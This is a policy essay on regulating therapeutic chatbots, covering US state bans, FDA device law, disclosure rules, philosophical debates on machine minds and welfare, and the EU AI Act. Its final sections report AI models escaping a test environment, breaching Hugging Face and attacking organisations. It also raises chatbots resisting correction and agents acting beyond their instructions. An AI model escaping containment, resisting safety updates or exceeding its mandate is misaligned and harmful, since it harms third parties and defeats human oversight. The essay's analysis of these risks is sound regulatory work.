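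Vermont has tried to avoid the conflict. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) permits software that the FDA has authorised, cleared or approved if a mental health professional prescribes or recommends it, so even an over-the-counter chatbot would need a professional's recommendation. But the exception belongs to a provision under which the professional "reviews and approves any mental health services". A prescription chatbot that talks to patients at night can operate in Vermont if this means approving the choice of treatment, but not if it means approving every reply.

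Maine exempts AI-based interventions authorised by the federal health department or its Medicare agency, according to Orrick. The FDA is part of that department, so its authorisation would presumably count, but it is less clear whether taking part in TEMPO would. Vermont and Maine both exempt approved research, so a university could test a chatbot like Therabot in either state.

Federal law might override some of these bans. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act stops states from adding device requirements that differ from the federal ones. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a device with premarket approval in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), but in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) it let patients' claims proceed against a device cleared through the 510(k) process. A chatbot with a De Novo grant would fall between the two. A state could also argue that it is regulating the practice of therapy, not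 the device.

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws more generally. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force in the Department of Justice to challenge those laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal funding from states with onerous rules. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes that the order lacks the power of an act of Congress to override state law. State legislators have continued to pursue AI laws. "We're pretty independent," the sponsor of an Illinois AI bill told the Associated Press, in a story The Nevada Independent carried.

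### How Utah makes room for a machine

A state can also adapt its practice law to let a machine do some of a professional's work. In Utah's October 2026 pilot, an AI system issues prescriptions for acne, and physicians review its work in stages, more closely at first than later.

Under such a scheme, officials can pick one narrow, fairly low-risk task and tie the system's independence to its record, without deciding whether the system is a kind of doctor. The approach resembles the competency assessment the FDA is considering for devices, but here a state applies it to work that its law normally reserves for licensed people.

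Therapy would be harder to fit into such a scheme. An acne prescription is a single decision that a physician can check in a minute, whereas a course of CBT consists of hundreds of replies. Therabot's researchers monitored every message, but only for a modest trial. A trial of a few hundred closely watched patients also cannot rule out a rare harm, which may be acceptable when the harm is irritation from a skin cream but not when it is encouragement to commit suicide.

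Utah's HB 452 gives the supplier of a therapy chatbot a defence against state accusations of unlawful practice if it has filed a safety policy and followed it. Licensed therapists must be involved in developing and reviewing the chatbot. The supplier must also test, before launch and regularly afterwards, that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human.

This standard is demanding, and the law gives no method for measuring the risk of human therapy. But a supplier can meet the standard with evidence, which is not possible under the Illinois ban. The Utah legislature added that nothing in the section recognises a chatbot as a licensed therapist, so meeting the standard does not change the chatbot's status.

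### Whether disclosure changes trust or attachment

Disclosure laws correct the false belief that a chatbot is human, but people can become attached to a chatbot they know isn't human. Therabot has "bot" in its name and shows a robot avatar throughout every conversation, yet its users rated their alliance with it highly. This suggests that a strong bond can form despite constant disclosure, although the trial had no version without the robot and so cannot show whether the avatar weakened the bond. At the FDA's November 2025 meeting, the military psychiatrist Anthony Becker described patients whose one-sided attachments to AI tools undermined their plans to see more people.

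Experiments that vary only what people are told about who is replying give mixed results. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018), in *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, told some participants that they were chatting with a program and others that they were chatting with a person, though a human wrote all the replies. Participants who talked about their feelings benefited about equally, whichever they believed. But Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

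A label can therefore change how a reply feels without removing the benefit of confiding. Both experiments used brief exchanges, so they are weak evidence about people who talk to the same chatbot every night for months. Neither tested repeated reminders, which several states now require. A reminder every three hours would rarely appear in a therapy app, since few people do CBT exercises for that long without a break. New York's notice at the start of the day's first conversation would reach far more users.

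The FDA's advisers discussed the same problem. At the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, asked how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a computer, so that they understand this but still get emotional help. Nicholas Jacobson described Therabot's name and avatar but did not suggest a frequency. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association, answering a related question about warnings on a patient's dashboard, said that people who get many alerts start to ignore them.

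Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist on the committee, argued that reminders cannot overcome automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output without checking it. He said people "just don't pay attention" to reminders and begin to treat the software as human. Maddox suggested that regulators should instead keep algorithms from doing things "that we believe belong in the province of humans".

Jacobson replied that psychotherapy works partly through the bond between patient and therapist, and that a therapeutic chatbot needs some such bond too. He thinks this bond should serve the treatment and not blur into companionship. If he is right, a reminder strong enough to prevent attachment might also make the treatment less effective.

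Maddox's argument also combines misplaced trust with attachment, though the two call for different remedies. A user may trust bad advice while knowing that it comes from a machine, as drivers do with faulty satellite navigation. Testing the advice addresses that error better than a notice that the chatbot is not human. Attachment is harmful mainly when it displaces relationships with other people or keeps someone from getting better care, and researchers can measure both effects. The committee still recommended explicit disclosure on the label, which is easy to provide and prevents plain deception even if it does little else.

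### What the laws assume about chatbots

Bans on chatbots using professional titles, and disclosure duties, depend only on the system not being a licensed human. Nobody disputes that, and it will remain true however capable the models become.

A ban on AI therapy can also rest on the chatbot not being human, because a state can discipline a therapist or withdraw their licence but cannot do either to a chatbot. The Illinois Act partly relies on this kind of reasoning, since its stated purpose is to protect consumers from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". The reasoning is much weaker once the FDA has reviewed a chatbot and can order its maker to correct it, because the system is then no longer unregulated.

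Supporters of the bans often also claim that chatbots harm patients or lack something a human therapist provides. Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy* reports that Mario Treto, who heads the Illinois regulator, contrasted "real, qualified professionals" with computer programs whose responses "harm patients". Some chatbots have given dangerous replies, but whether a particular chatbot does more harm than good is a question for a clinical trial. In Maine, an opinion piece in the Sun Journal argued that chatbots do not offer the perspective and nuance that a person brings to therapy. That claim about what chatbots can do is much less settled than the fact that they are not people.

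The exceptions also suggest that these laws depend on more than qualifications. Illinois exempts peer support and religious counselling, which people can provide without a therapist's licence. Vermont's list of mental health professionals includes peer support providers and psychotherapists who are neither licensed nor certified. Such a person may offer support that a chatbot may not, even if the chatbot has performed well in a trial. This distinction need not reflect a low opinion of chatbots, since a peer supporter draws on lived experience, reaches only a few people at a time, and can be held responsible for what they say.

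Legislators may also want people to receive this kind of care from other people, a value they can hold without claiming that machines are incapable of therapy. Maddox's phrase about the province of humans fits this value well. But a trial cannot refute a value, so legislators who hold it should say so and accept that some patients may go without a treatment that works. If a ban rests on the belief that chatbots are unsafe or ineffective, it needs a way to allow a chatbot that is shown to be safe and effective. Vermont and Maine provide for this through their exceptions for research and federal authorisation, while Illinois would have to amend its Act.

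## Which questions about a chatbot's nature can stay open

Supporters of the therapy bans often answer questions that device regulators leave open, such as whether a chatbot lacks something that a human therapist brings. Four such questions matter for therapeutic chatbots: whether the chatbots understand their users, whether they can share a relationship with them, whether they are tools or agents, and whether they have experiences. Regulators can set some of these questions aside without losing anything, depending on which decision they are making.

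### The case for leaving them open

There is no agreed test for understanding or experience in a machine. People judge each other's minds by words and behaviour. Hartford and Stein (2024) point out in *The Machine Speaks* that when someone puts a thought or feeling into words, we usually ask for no further evidence that they have it. The same evidence is much weaker for a language model, because it learned to write from the text of people who do think and feel. It would probably write "I understand how hard this is" whether or not it understood anything.

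A regulator that waited for a test of a chatbot's nature would keep patients waiting, possibly for decades. Researchers can already measure whether a chatbot's users recover, how many get worse and how often it misses a suicidal message.

People who disagree about minds can still agree on a rule. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how parties to legal controversies often agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

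Suppose one of the FDA's advisers thinks language models understand what they read and another thinks they only imitate understanding. Both can accept that a company must show its chatbot recognises suicidal messages before selling it to depressed patients, even though the first expects the chatbot to pass the test and the second expects it to fail. Sunstein considers such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show each other respect.

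The political philosopher John Rawls defended avoiding such disputes on principle. His *Justice as Fairness* (1985) argued that a democracy's public conception of justice should be as independent as possible of controversial philosophical and religious doctrines. He called this the "method of avoidance". He wanted to avoid these questions because "we think them too important" and because there is no way to resolve them politically. In his view, a state could get everyone to agree on them only by infringing basic liberties.

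Rawls was writing about the main institutions of a society and did not claim that his argument held for anything smaller, but it extends quite well to medical devices. If the FDA refused to authorize a chatbot because machines have no inner life, the company and its patients could object that the agency was enforcing a doctrine many citizens reject. People with any view of machine minds could check the agency's reason if it refused because more users than controls had attempted suicide.

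### When avoidance takes a side

Michael Sandel, another political philosopher, thought Rawls underestimated how hard it is to avoid such questions. In *Political Liberalism*, a review of Rawls's later book of the same name, Sandel (1994) argued that whether people can reasonably set aside a grave moral question depends partly on its true answer. For example, the state can more easily stay neutral about the moral status of a fetus if a fetus really does differ from a baby in the relevant way. If it does not, staying neutral means permitting something very close to murder. Sandel supported abortion rights but thought their defenders had to argue for that difference.

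Sandel's other example is the 1858 debates between Stephen Douglas and Abraham Lincoln. Douglas wanted each territory to decide on slavery for itself because he thought Americans would never agree on whether it was wrong. Lincoln replied that only someone who saw nothing wrong in slavery could be indifferent to the outcome. Douglas presented his policy as neutral, but it was reasonable only if slavery was not wrong.

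Sandel also doubted that people disagree less about justice than about religion or the good life. Similarly, regulators who stop asking whether a chatbot understands must still decide how much evidence is enough, and the arguments over waiting lists and monitoring after sale show that people dispute this too. Trials and safety reports can narrow that dispute, but they have done little to narrow the one about machine minds.

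Rawls anticipated part of the objection. He admitted that a theorist can disclaim metaphysics and still rely on it without noticing. In a footnote, he suggested that any metaphysical assumptions left in his own theory might be too general to distinguish between rival doctrines, such as materialism and idealism, in which case they would not affect the theory's content. This suggests a way to tell harmless avoidance from the kind Lincoln attacked.

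### The same-ruling test

A question can stay open when every serious answer to it gives the same ruling. An answer is serious if some well-informed people still hold it after looking at the evidence. Officials could apply the test in three steps:

1. Name one decision, such as whether to authorise a chatbot for depression.
2. List the serious answers to the question about its nature.
3. Suppose that each answer is true in turn, keep the measured facts the same, and work out what the decision should be.

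Regulators can ignore a question about a chatbot's nature if every answer leads to the same decision. Otherwise, they have to find evidence that rules out some of the answers, choose a rule whose drawbacks are tolerable whichever answer is right, or take a side and say so.

A question can stay open under this test if officials can apply a rule without answering it and ignoring it could not lead them to a wrong decision. Officials can almost always write a rule that meets the first condition, and Douglas had one. The MHRA's insomnia example also meets the second, because no theory of what sleep is for would change the product's medical purpose. Douglas's policy fails the second condition, because a government that believed slavery to be a grave wrong should have decided differently.

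The second step is the weak point because deciding which answers are serious already requires some view of the subject. An official who finds machine experience absurd will leave it off the list, and the question will then pass easily. The list also has to change as models do. An answer that was far-fetched for a scripted program like Woebot may be a serious one for a model that can converse with experts at their level.

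### Understanding

Most decisions about a therapeutic chatbot can be based on test results, without settling whether it understands. Suppose the example chatbot catches nearly every suicidal message in a large benchmark, and its users recover faster than people using a scripted program. If these results will hold for future patients, even someone who thinks the chatbot merely predicts words has no reason to keep it from them. Nor would anyone have a reason to authorise it if the results were bad, even if they thought it understood.

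Understanding might matter because of that proviso. A user who has been miserable for months might write one evening that she has given her cat to a neighbour and feels calm at last. A good therapist would worry, because people sometimes settle their affairs and become calm before a suicide attempt. A benchmark built from more explicit messages would not cover hers. If a chatbot scored well on that benchmark by matching patterns, its score would be weak evidence of how it would reply to her.

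Kabrel (2025) argues in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* that chatbots lack a grounding in context and may therefore affirm a delusion or a thought of self-harm. He notes that most trials study people with mild to moderate depression or anxiety who are motivated and not in crisis. Researchers have therefore done the least testing on cases that are often the most dangerous.

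Go provides a real example of such a gap. In 2023 an amateur player, Kellin Pelrine, repeatedly beat a program that could outplay professionals, using a strategy that a human opponent would easily have spotted. Many thousands of ordinary games had not revealed the weakness. Researchers found it by training another program to look for ways to win. They did not need to settle whether the program understood Go, which the sceptics can still deny, and a regulator would not need to settle that question about a chatbot either. It could require a company to hire people and use other models to search for conversations that its chatbot handles badly.

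Before the results are in, someone who doubts that the chatbot understands will want it tested on more unusual cases than someone who is confident that it does, and will also want a human on call. A regulator can hold everybody to the doubter's standard. That seems right for Label C ("treats major depressive disorder"), but the extra testing will leave some people without any treatment in the meantime.

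Whether a chatbot really understands anyone matters less to regulators as it builds a record with unfamiliar cases. Once that record is long, philosophers may still deny that it understands, but officials can leave the question open because the answer no longer helps them predict what will happen to the next patient.

### Relationship

A chatbot and its user can agree on a goal, such as leaving the house twice a week, and on tasks that lead to it. The emotional bond is the harder part of the therapeutic alliance. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* calls the alliance one of the most robust mechanisms of change in psychotherapy. Patients who trust their therapist are thought to become less defensive and able to talk about things they would otherwise avoid. People disagree about whether such a bond requires the other party to have a mind.

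Hartford and Stein review both sides of the debate over whether a chatbot can hold a therapeutic conversation. Some philosophers argue that it can't, because such a conversation depends on two people attending to the same thing and recognising each other, and with a chatbot there is nobody else there. Others think that the patient only has to feel supported and be encouraged to reflect. They object that requiring a second mind rules chatbots out by definition, and that a second mind doesn't guarantee insight, since human therapists regularly fail to bring any about.

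Hartford and Stein find this second view compelling. The remark about human therapists shows only that a second mind is not enough for good therapy, and a second mind might still be necessary.

With a trial, a regulator can decide whether a therapeutic chatbot is effective while leaving open whether therapy works only through a bond that both sides share. Patients should do worse with a chatbot than with a therapist if the bond must be shared, but they might do equally well if it is enough for the patient to feel one. In both cases the regulator should judge effectiveness by how patients do.

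But the trial has to measure more than symptom scores. Kabrel argues that equal falls in those scores would not make the two treatments equivalent. Most chatbot trials report results after six to eight weeks, but he wants them to follow participants for at least six to twelve months and count relapses. He also lists aims of therapy that a depression questionnaire leaves out, such as being able to form close friendships or come to terms with a painful past.

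If a shared bond matters, its absence might show up in those results long before it affected a PHQ-9 score. A regulator that looks only at short-term symptoms is therefore assuming something about what therapy is for. That assumption is easier to defend for a product that claims only to relieve symptoms than for one whose maker presents it as a replacement for a therapist.

Kabrel's most specific doubt is about conflict. In human therapy, patients sometimes become angry with the therapist or feel misunderstood. Working through such a rupture can be part of the treatment, particularly for people with personality disorders or a history of damaging relationships. Nobody knows yet whether a chatbot can help users in this way. If it gave way as soon as a user complained, it would avoid the quarrel, but the user wouldn't learn how to work through one.

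The type of therapy matters too. CBT relies heavily on exercises, which a patient can do with a workbook. In psychodynamic therapy, as Hartford and Stein describe it, the patient has feelings towards the therapist, the therapist has feelings in return, and working through both leads to change. If a company claimed to offer psychodynamic therapy through a chatbot, a regulator could test whether the product helped people. But to judge whether the product delivered that therapy, the regulator would need a view on whether a chatbot can have feelings towards a patient.

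Grodniewicz and Hohol argue in *Waiting for a digital therapist* that developers may need to know much more about why human therapy works before they can reproduce it. They consider it unclear whether anything non-human can provide a relationship, if therapy requires one. Companies therefore have good reason to study how their products work as well as whether they do. This uncertainty is a weaker reason to withhold a product that has done well in trials, because therapists also practise without a settled account of why their patients improve.

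Regulators can easily rule that a company should not advertise that its chatbot cares about the user. Sceptics will call the claim false, and people who think it might be true have to admit that the company cannot prove it.

### Tool or agent

In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy*, the bioethicists Jana Sedlakova and Manuel Trachsel (2023) put agency at the centre of the debate about therapeutic chatbots by asking whether a chatbot is a tool or an agent. They argue that it cannot be an equal conversational partner as a human therapist is, and that its role should therefore be limited to specific functions. One reply, *Responsible Use of CAI* (2023), reports their view that chatbots do not meet the conditions for full agency. In another, van Lingen, Giesbertz and colleagues (2023) argue the thesis stated in their title, *Why We Should Understand Conversational AI as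 a Tool*.

According to DIZH's *DSI Insights* (2025), Sedlakova has since suggested a third description, in which a chatbot is seen as a fictional character. A character in a novel can comfort a reader who knows that the character does not exist, so the idea explains how people can benefit from a chatbot without being deceived. It fits less well when the chatbot gives advice, because a character in a novel does not suggest what a particular reader should do, and so nobody has to check beforehand whether the suggestion is safe.

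None of the three descriptions changes whether the example chatbot is a medical device. Someone who holds any of them can accept the recommendation to limit a chatbot to specific functions. A regulator does something similar when it authorises a product for one intended purpose.

Whether a chatbot is a tool or an agent could matter more after it harms someone, but the law can hold its maker liable either way. If the chatbot is a tool, its maker is liable as for any defective product. If it is an agent, the law can treat its maker like an employer, who usually has to pay for harm that staff cause at work even though they are full agents. Holding the chatbot itself liable would leave the victim with nothing, because it has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose.

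Companies have an incentive to blame the chatbot for what it says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from the airline's website chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The maker of a therapeutic chatbot might argue more subtly that a harmful reply was the model's own unforeseeable choice. The question of whether a chatbot is a tool or an agent can stay open only as long as courts and legislators refuse that defence.

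Regulating a therapy chatbot is harder when there is no maker to sue. Someone could anonymously publish one built on a model anyone can download, and other people could keep copies running for years. Officials could still act against an app store or hosting company. If none was within reach, there would be nobody to take over the chatbot's responsibilities, and the law would need another way to stop it or compensate the people it harmed.

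### Experience

Device law protects patients and does not consider the interests of devices, since devices such as thermometers and pacemakers have none. This is fine for decisions about patients. A chatbot's maker should have to show that the chatbot is safe and relieves depression, whether or not it feels anything.

Decisions about how to treat the chatbot itself depend on whether it has experiences. Before launch, a company might have other programs play abusive or desperate users in a hundred thousand conversations, then delete the version that performed worst. This is careful engineering if the chatbot has no experiences, but if it can suffer, the company should weigh that suffering against patient safety and look for a test that causes less of it. Device law encourages such tests without addressing the question, so in practice it treats the chatbot as if it cannot suffer. Sandel criticised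 this kind of neutrality, which claims to leave a question open but is harmless only if one particular answer is true.

Whether a chatbot matters morally is a pressing question only if the answer could plausibly be yes. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues (2024) argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have a kind of agency that matters morally. They did not claim that any existing system was conscious. They recommended that AI companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of either, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

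Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argues instead that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported, in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, that Suleyman called protecting models' welfare "very dangerous". His reason is that models will become very hard to control if they are taught in training that their welfare matters.

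This second argument does not depend on the first. Even if chatbots could suffer, training them to defend their own interests might make them resist correction, and a therapeutic chatbot that resisted a safety update would endanger patients. But this is an argument only against training models that way, not against research into whether they have experiences or against rules that apply only to users.

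#### Anthropic's ban on cruelty

Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, but in October 2026 it announced such a rule, a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards them. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, explains that users may still get frustrated, criticise the model or test it, and that Anthropic enforces the ban mainly by having Claude end the conversation.

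This rule, for example, has tolerable drawbacks whether or not Claude can suffer. It prevents some of the worst treatment if Claude can suffer, and otherwise it only stops some users from being pointlessly cruel to it.

The harm could be greater in therapy. A patient may attack a chatbot viciously because they are ill, and according to Kabrel such an outburst can begin useful work. A chatbot that ended the conversation would abandon the patient at the worst moment. The ban is worded narrowly, so it probably doesn't apply to most such patients. When Anthropic first gave Claude the ability to end conversations, in August 2025, it said it had told the model not to do so when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Still, a company that built a medical device on a model with this ability would have to test when the model uses it, or have it turned off.

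People can support a ban on cruelty to chatbots without thinking that chatbots have feelings, for instance because they do not want users to get into the habit of being cruel. Rawls's article contains a warning about relying on such reasons. He observed that in slave societies, laws against mistreating slaves rested on the claims of slaveholders or the general interests of society, never on the claims of the slaves. Such laws protect someone only while it suits others, a weakness one can see without likening chatbots to enslaved people. If chatbots turned out to have experiences, a ban that existed only to protect users' manners would have the right result but would give way as soon as it stopped serving users' interests.

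#### What users may come to believe

In *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that developers should, as far as possible, avoid creating systems whose moral standing is unclear. They should also design every system to invite emotional reactions appropriate to its standing. Otherwise, users and owners may make real sacrifices for a system that has no needs, or mistreat one that matters morally. The first mistake is a particular danger for lonely or depressed people, who might stay up all night so that a chatbot is not left alone.

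Schwitzgebel's principle as a whole fails the same-ruling test, because the appropriate design depends on whether the chatbot has feelings. It should appear to have them if it does, and not otherwise.

Companies should not train a therapeutic chatbot to keep users subscribed by telling them it misses them, and people who disagree about the chatbot's nature can accept this rule. Suleyman, who has argued against building AI that seems conscious, has good reason to agree. So does someone who takes AI welfare seriously, because a line added for marketing is no evidence that the chatbot needs anything, and such lines would make genuine signs of need harder to recognise. This would be the kind of agreement Sunstein describes, in which people accept a particular rule for different reasons.

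The same distinction applies to the wording of disclosures. Telling users "you are talking to a machine" leaves open whether the chatbot has experiences, while telling them "this program has no feelings" does not. Most experts would accept the second statement for today's therapeutic chatbots, but a legislature that wrote it into a statute would have to amend the law if expert opinion changed.

### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

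Joel Leibo and colleagues would also leave questions about personhood open. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), they treat personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society assigns for practical reasons. The bundle includes the entity's obligations to everyone else and everyone else's obligations to it, which we call its rights. It can differ between kinds of entity; a company, for example, can own property and owe taxes, but it cannot vote.

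Leibo and colleagues want to separate the rights and responsibilities that make up personhood and recombine them for the different roles that AI systems may play. For an agent that causes harm and has no owner, their model is a ship. Under maritime law, a creditor can bring a claim against the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it even if the owner is out of reach. Their other model is the Whanganui River, which New Zealand made a legal person in 2017, with guardians to act on its behalf. They think a "generative elder", an AI system that matters to people because of their relationship with it, may need this kind of personhood, in which people have obligations to it.

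The legal treatment of ships is a helpful model for regulating anonymous therapy chatbots. A state could require any chatbot that offers therapy to have a registered identity and an insurance fund, and could let injured users claim against the fund even if nobody could find the developer. Officials would not have to decide whether the chatbot was an agent in any deeper sense. An unregistered chatbot would have no fund, though, so the state would still need a way to block it.

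With an ordinary commercial chatbot, the same legal device could do harm. If the chatbot carries the obligations, its maker may try to drop them, and a company could set up a poorly funded "person" to absorb the lawsuits. In 2017, the European Parliament raised a similar worry when it asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". More than 150 experts later signed an open letter against the idea. A chatbot's obligations should therefore add to its maker's and never replace them.

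The proposal is also less neutral than it appears, because it denies one of the competing doctrines about personhood. Leibo and colleagues write that personhood is best understood as something people determine collectively, not as an "intrinsic metaphysical property". Rawls's method neither asserted nor denied any of the competing doctrines it dealt with.

If a society's decisions are all there is to personhood, it is hard to say what a slave society got wrong when it refused to recognise some human beings as persons. Leibo and colleagues could reply that such a society assigned the bundle badly, given what its victims could suffer. But then the capacity to suffer limits how a society may assign rights, so the question about experience still matters.

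A legislature could use the bundle without accepting the theory behind it. It could require a chatbot to register and carry insurance for practical reasons, and say in the statute that this does not settle whether anyone owes the chatbot anything. Utah did something similar when it gave suppliers of therapy chatbots a legal defence and added that this did not make the chatbots licensed therapists. The approach works for obligations that protect people, but a legislature cannot use it to decide whether a chatbot should have protections for its own sake, because the practical reasons for granting or refusing them depend on whether the chatbot has a welfare to protect.

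## Whether regulation by purpose extends to general AI systems

Device regulators can put off the question of what a chatbot is because they know what it is for. If a company sells a chatbot for depression, regulators can ask whether it relieves depression and whom it harms. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no single purpose that regulators could test them against. Companies also sell AI agents, which plan and carry out their own steps towards a goal, such as running programs, sending emails or buying things.

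### What device law takes for granted

Under Label C ("treats major depressive disorder"), the example chatbot meets four conditions that make device law workable. Its maker has stated a purpose and controls the claims about the product. Researchers can measure whether patients improve. If the chatbot fails, it mainly harms its users.

The purpose of a general-purpose model, such as "helping with any task", is too broad for a reviewer to know which tasks to examine or how well the model must do them. With an agent, the customer sets the goal after the sale and the agent chooses the steps. If a small firm tells an agent to cut its computing bill, the agent might cancel one contract, renegotiate another and delete files that nobody has opened for a year, without the developer or the customer having chosen any of these actions.

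The developer of a general model controls its own advertising, but not the claims of companies that build products on the model. One company may sell its product as a tutor and another as a therapist. If anyone can download the model, the developer may never learn that these products exist.

It is also hard to say what a trial of a general model would measure, because the model has thousands of uses and there is no common scale for weighing better computer code against worse replies to suicidal users. An agent's success at cutting a firm's computing bill is easier to measure, but a lower bill does not show whether the files it deleted included the firm's only copy of its accounts.

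The assumption that the people harmed are users fails most seriously for general AI systems. Patients choose to use a therapeutic chatbot, can read its warnings, and can stop using it or report it, whereas someone whose website an AI agent attacks had no such choice. General models can also help their users harm other people, such as by finding weaknesses in a stranger's software, and a user who wanted that help will have no reason to complain about the product.

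These problems shrink when a company builds a general model into a product with one purpose, because the FDA can then judge the finished device. Agents are harder to regulate by purpose. According to Covington, the FDA thinks some agentic systems could be devices, depending on their functionality, while others may fall outside device law, and it has not proposed a separate framework for them. An agent that books appointments for a clinic could move from outside device law to inside it during a single conversation if it starts counselling a caller who sounds desperate.

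### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Union has tried to regulate AI in general by purpose, so its AI Act is the best test of how far this approach extends. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, which it defined in much the same terms as medical device law. The draft banned a few uses and placed strict duties on high-risk ones, such as hiring, credit scoring and the safety functions of regulated products. It set no requirements for most other systems.

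A general model did not fit this scheme, because it could rank job applicants or write poems. Member states were already discussing how to deal with such systems when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity made the gap hard to ignore. Lawmakers kept the purpose-based rules and added a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The duties in that chapter have applied since August 2025.

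The chapter covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Whatever a model's purpose, its provider must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. These are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications, and 10^25 is ten trillion trillion of them. For a typical language model, a common estimate of the total is

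training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are words or pieces of words. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. A company can work this out before training starts, which is the main attraction of the rule. Clinical effects, by contrast, are unknown until patients have used the product.

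A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, based on criteria such as their number of users. Providers of designated models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

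Training compute is a proxy for capability and a poor guide to the risks of using a chatbot for therapy. A small model trained to flatter its users could be far more dangerous to a person with delusions than a large one trained to disagree politely. The compute threshold suits risks that grow with general ability, such as hacking, so it complements device law but does not replace it.

### Who is responsible when the purpose changes

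Under Article 25 of the AI Act, another company can take over the duties of a high-risk system's provider in three ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

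If an online clinic offers patients a general-purpose assistant as a treatment for major depression, it gives the assistant the purpose that Label C states for the example chatbot. Once the high-risk duties apply, the clinic would have to meet them as the provider, and it would probably also count as the manufacturer of a medical device. The assistant's developer would no longer be the provider of that particular system.

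The developer must still cooperate with the clinic and supply the information and technical access it needs. But this duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the clinic fully responsible for the system with much less information about it. The documentation duty for general-purpose models partly addresses this problem, though it was not designed to explain how one model behaves with depressed patients.

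The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address a different change, in which a company trains an existing model further. As a rule of thumb, the company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A start-up that trains a model on a few thousand therapy conversations would use far less than that, so it would have no duties as a model provider, even if the training made the model's replies to suicidal users much worse. Device law would have to address that problem in the finished product.

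Article 25 applies when a business gives a system a new purpose. It does little for a depressed person who privately uses a general assistant as a therapist, because no company has offered the assistant for that use. The AI Act therefore has the same gap that the wellness label exposes in device law.

The article is even harder to apply to agents. An employer who tells a general agent to rank job applicants has arguably given it a high-risk purpose. But if the employer only asks the agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent scores the applicants and rejects half of them without being told to, it has done high-risk work that neither the developer nor the employer specified. A court could say that the employer should have expected this, but the employer would then be responsible for foreseeable behaviour rather than for a purpose it had chosen.

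### A break-in during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were being evaluated and had escaped the environment meant to contain them. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

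A review based on intended purpose would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face and would have assessed the wrong risks. The harm occurred during a test, before any sale, and the victim was not a customer, so better labels or instructions would have made no difference. Device law has rules for research before sale, including ethics review of clinical trials, but they protect participants and are not designed for a product that leaves the laboratory and damages another company's computers.

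The break-ins have become the first major test of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

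The companies may have a good legal defence because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that may arise from developing a model, as well as from selling and using it. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter think the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

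If the exclusion prevails, Europe's capability-based rules will have the same weakness as its device rules, because both will apply only once a product reaches the market. Officials can apply a compute threshold on the day training starts, but only if the law lets them act that early.

### Rules that start from the model or its developer

American states have written laws for the most capable models, known as frontier models. The best known are California's SB 53, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which followed in December. By August 2026, three states had enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The table compares the two laws with the European rules and a proposal by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan.

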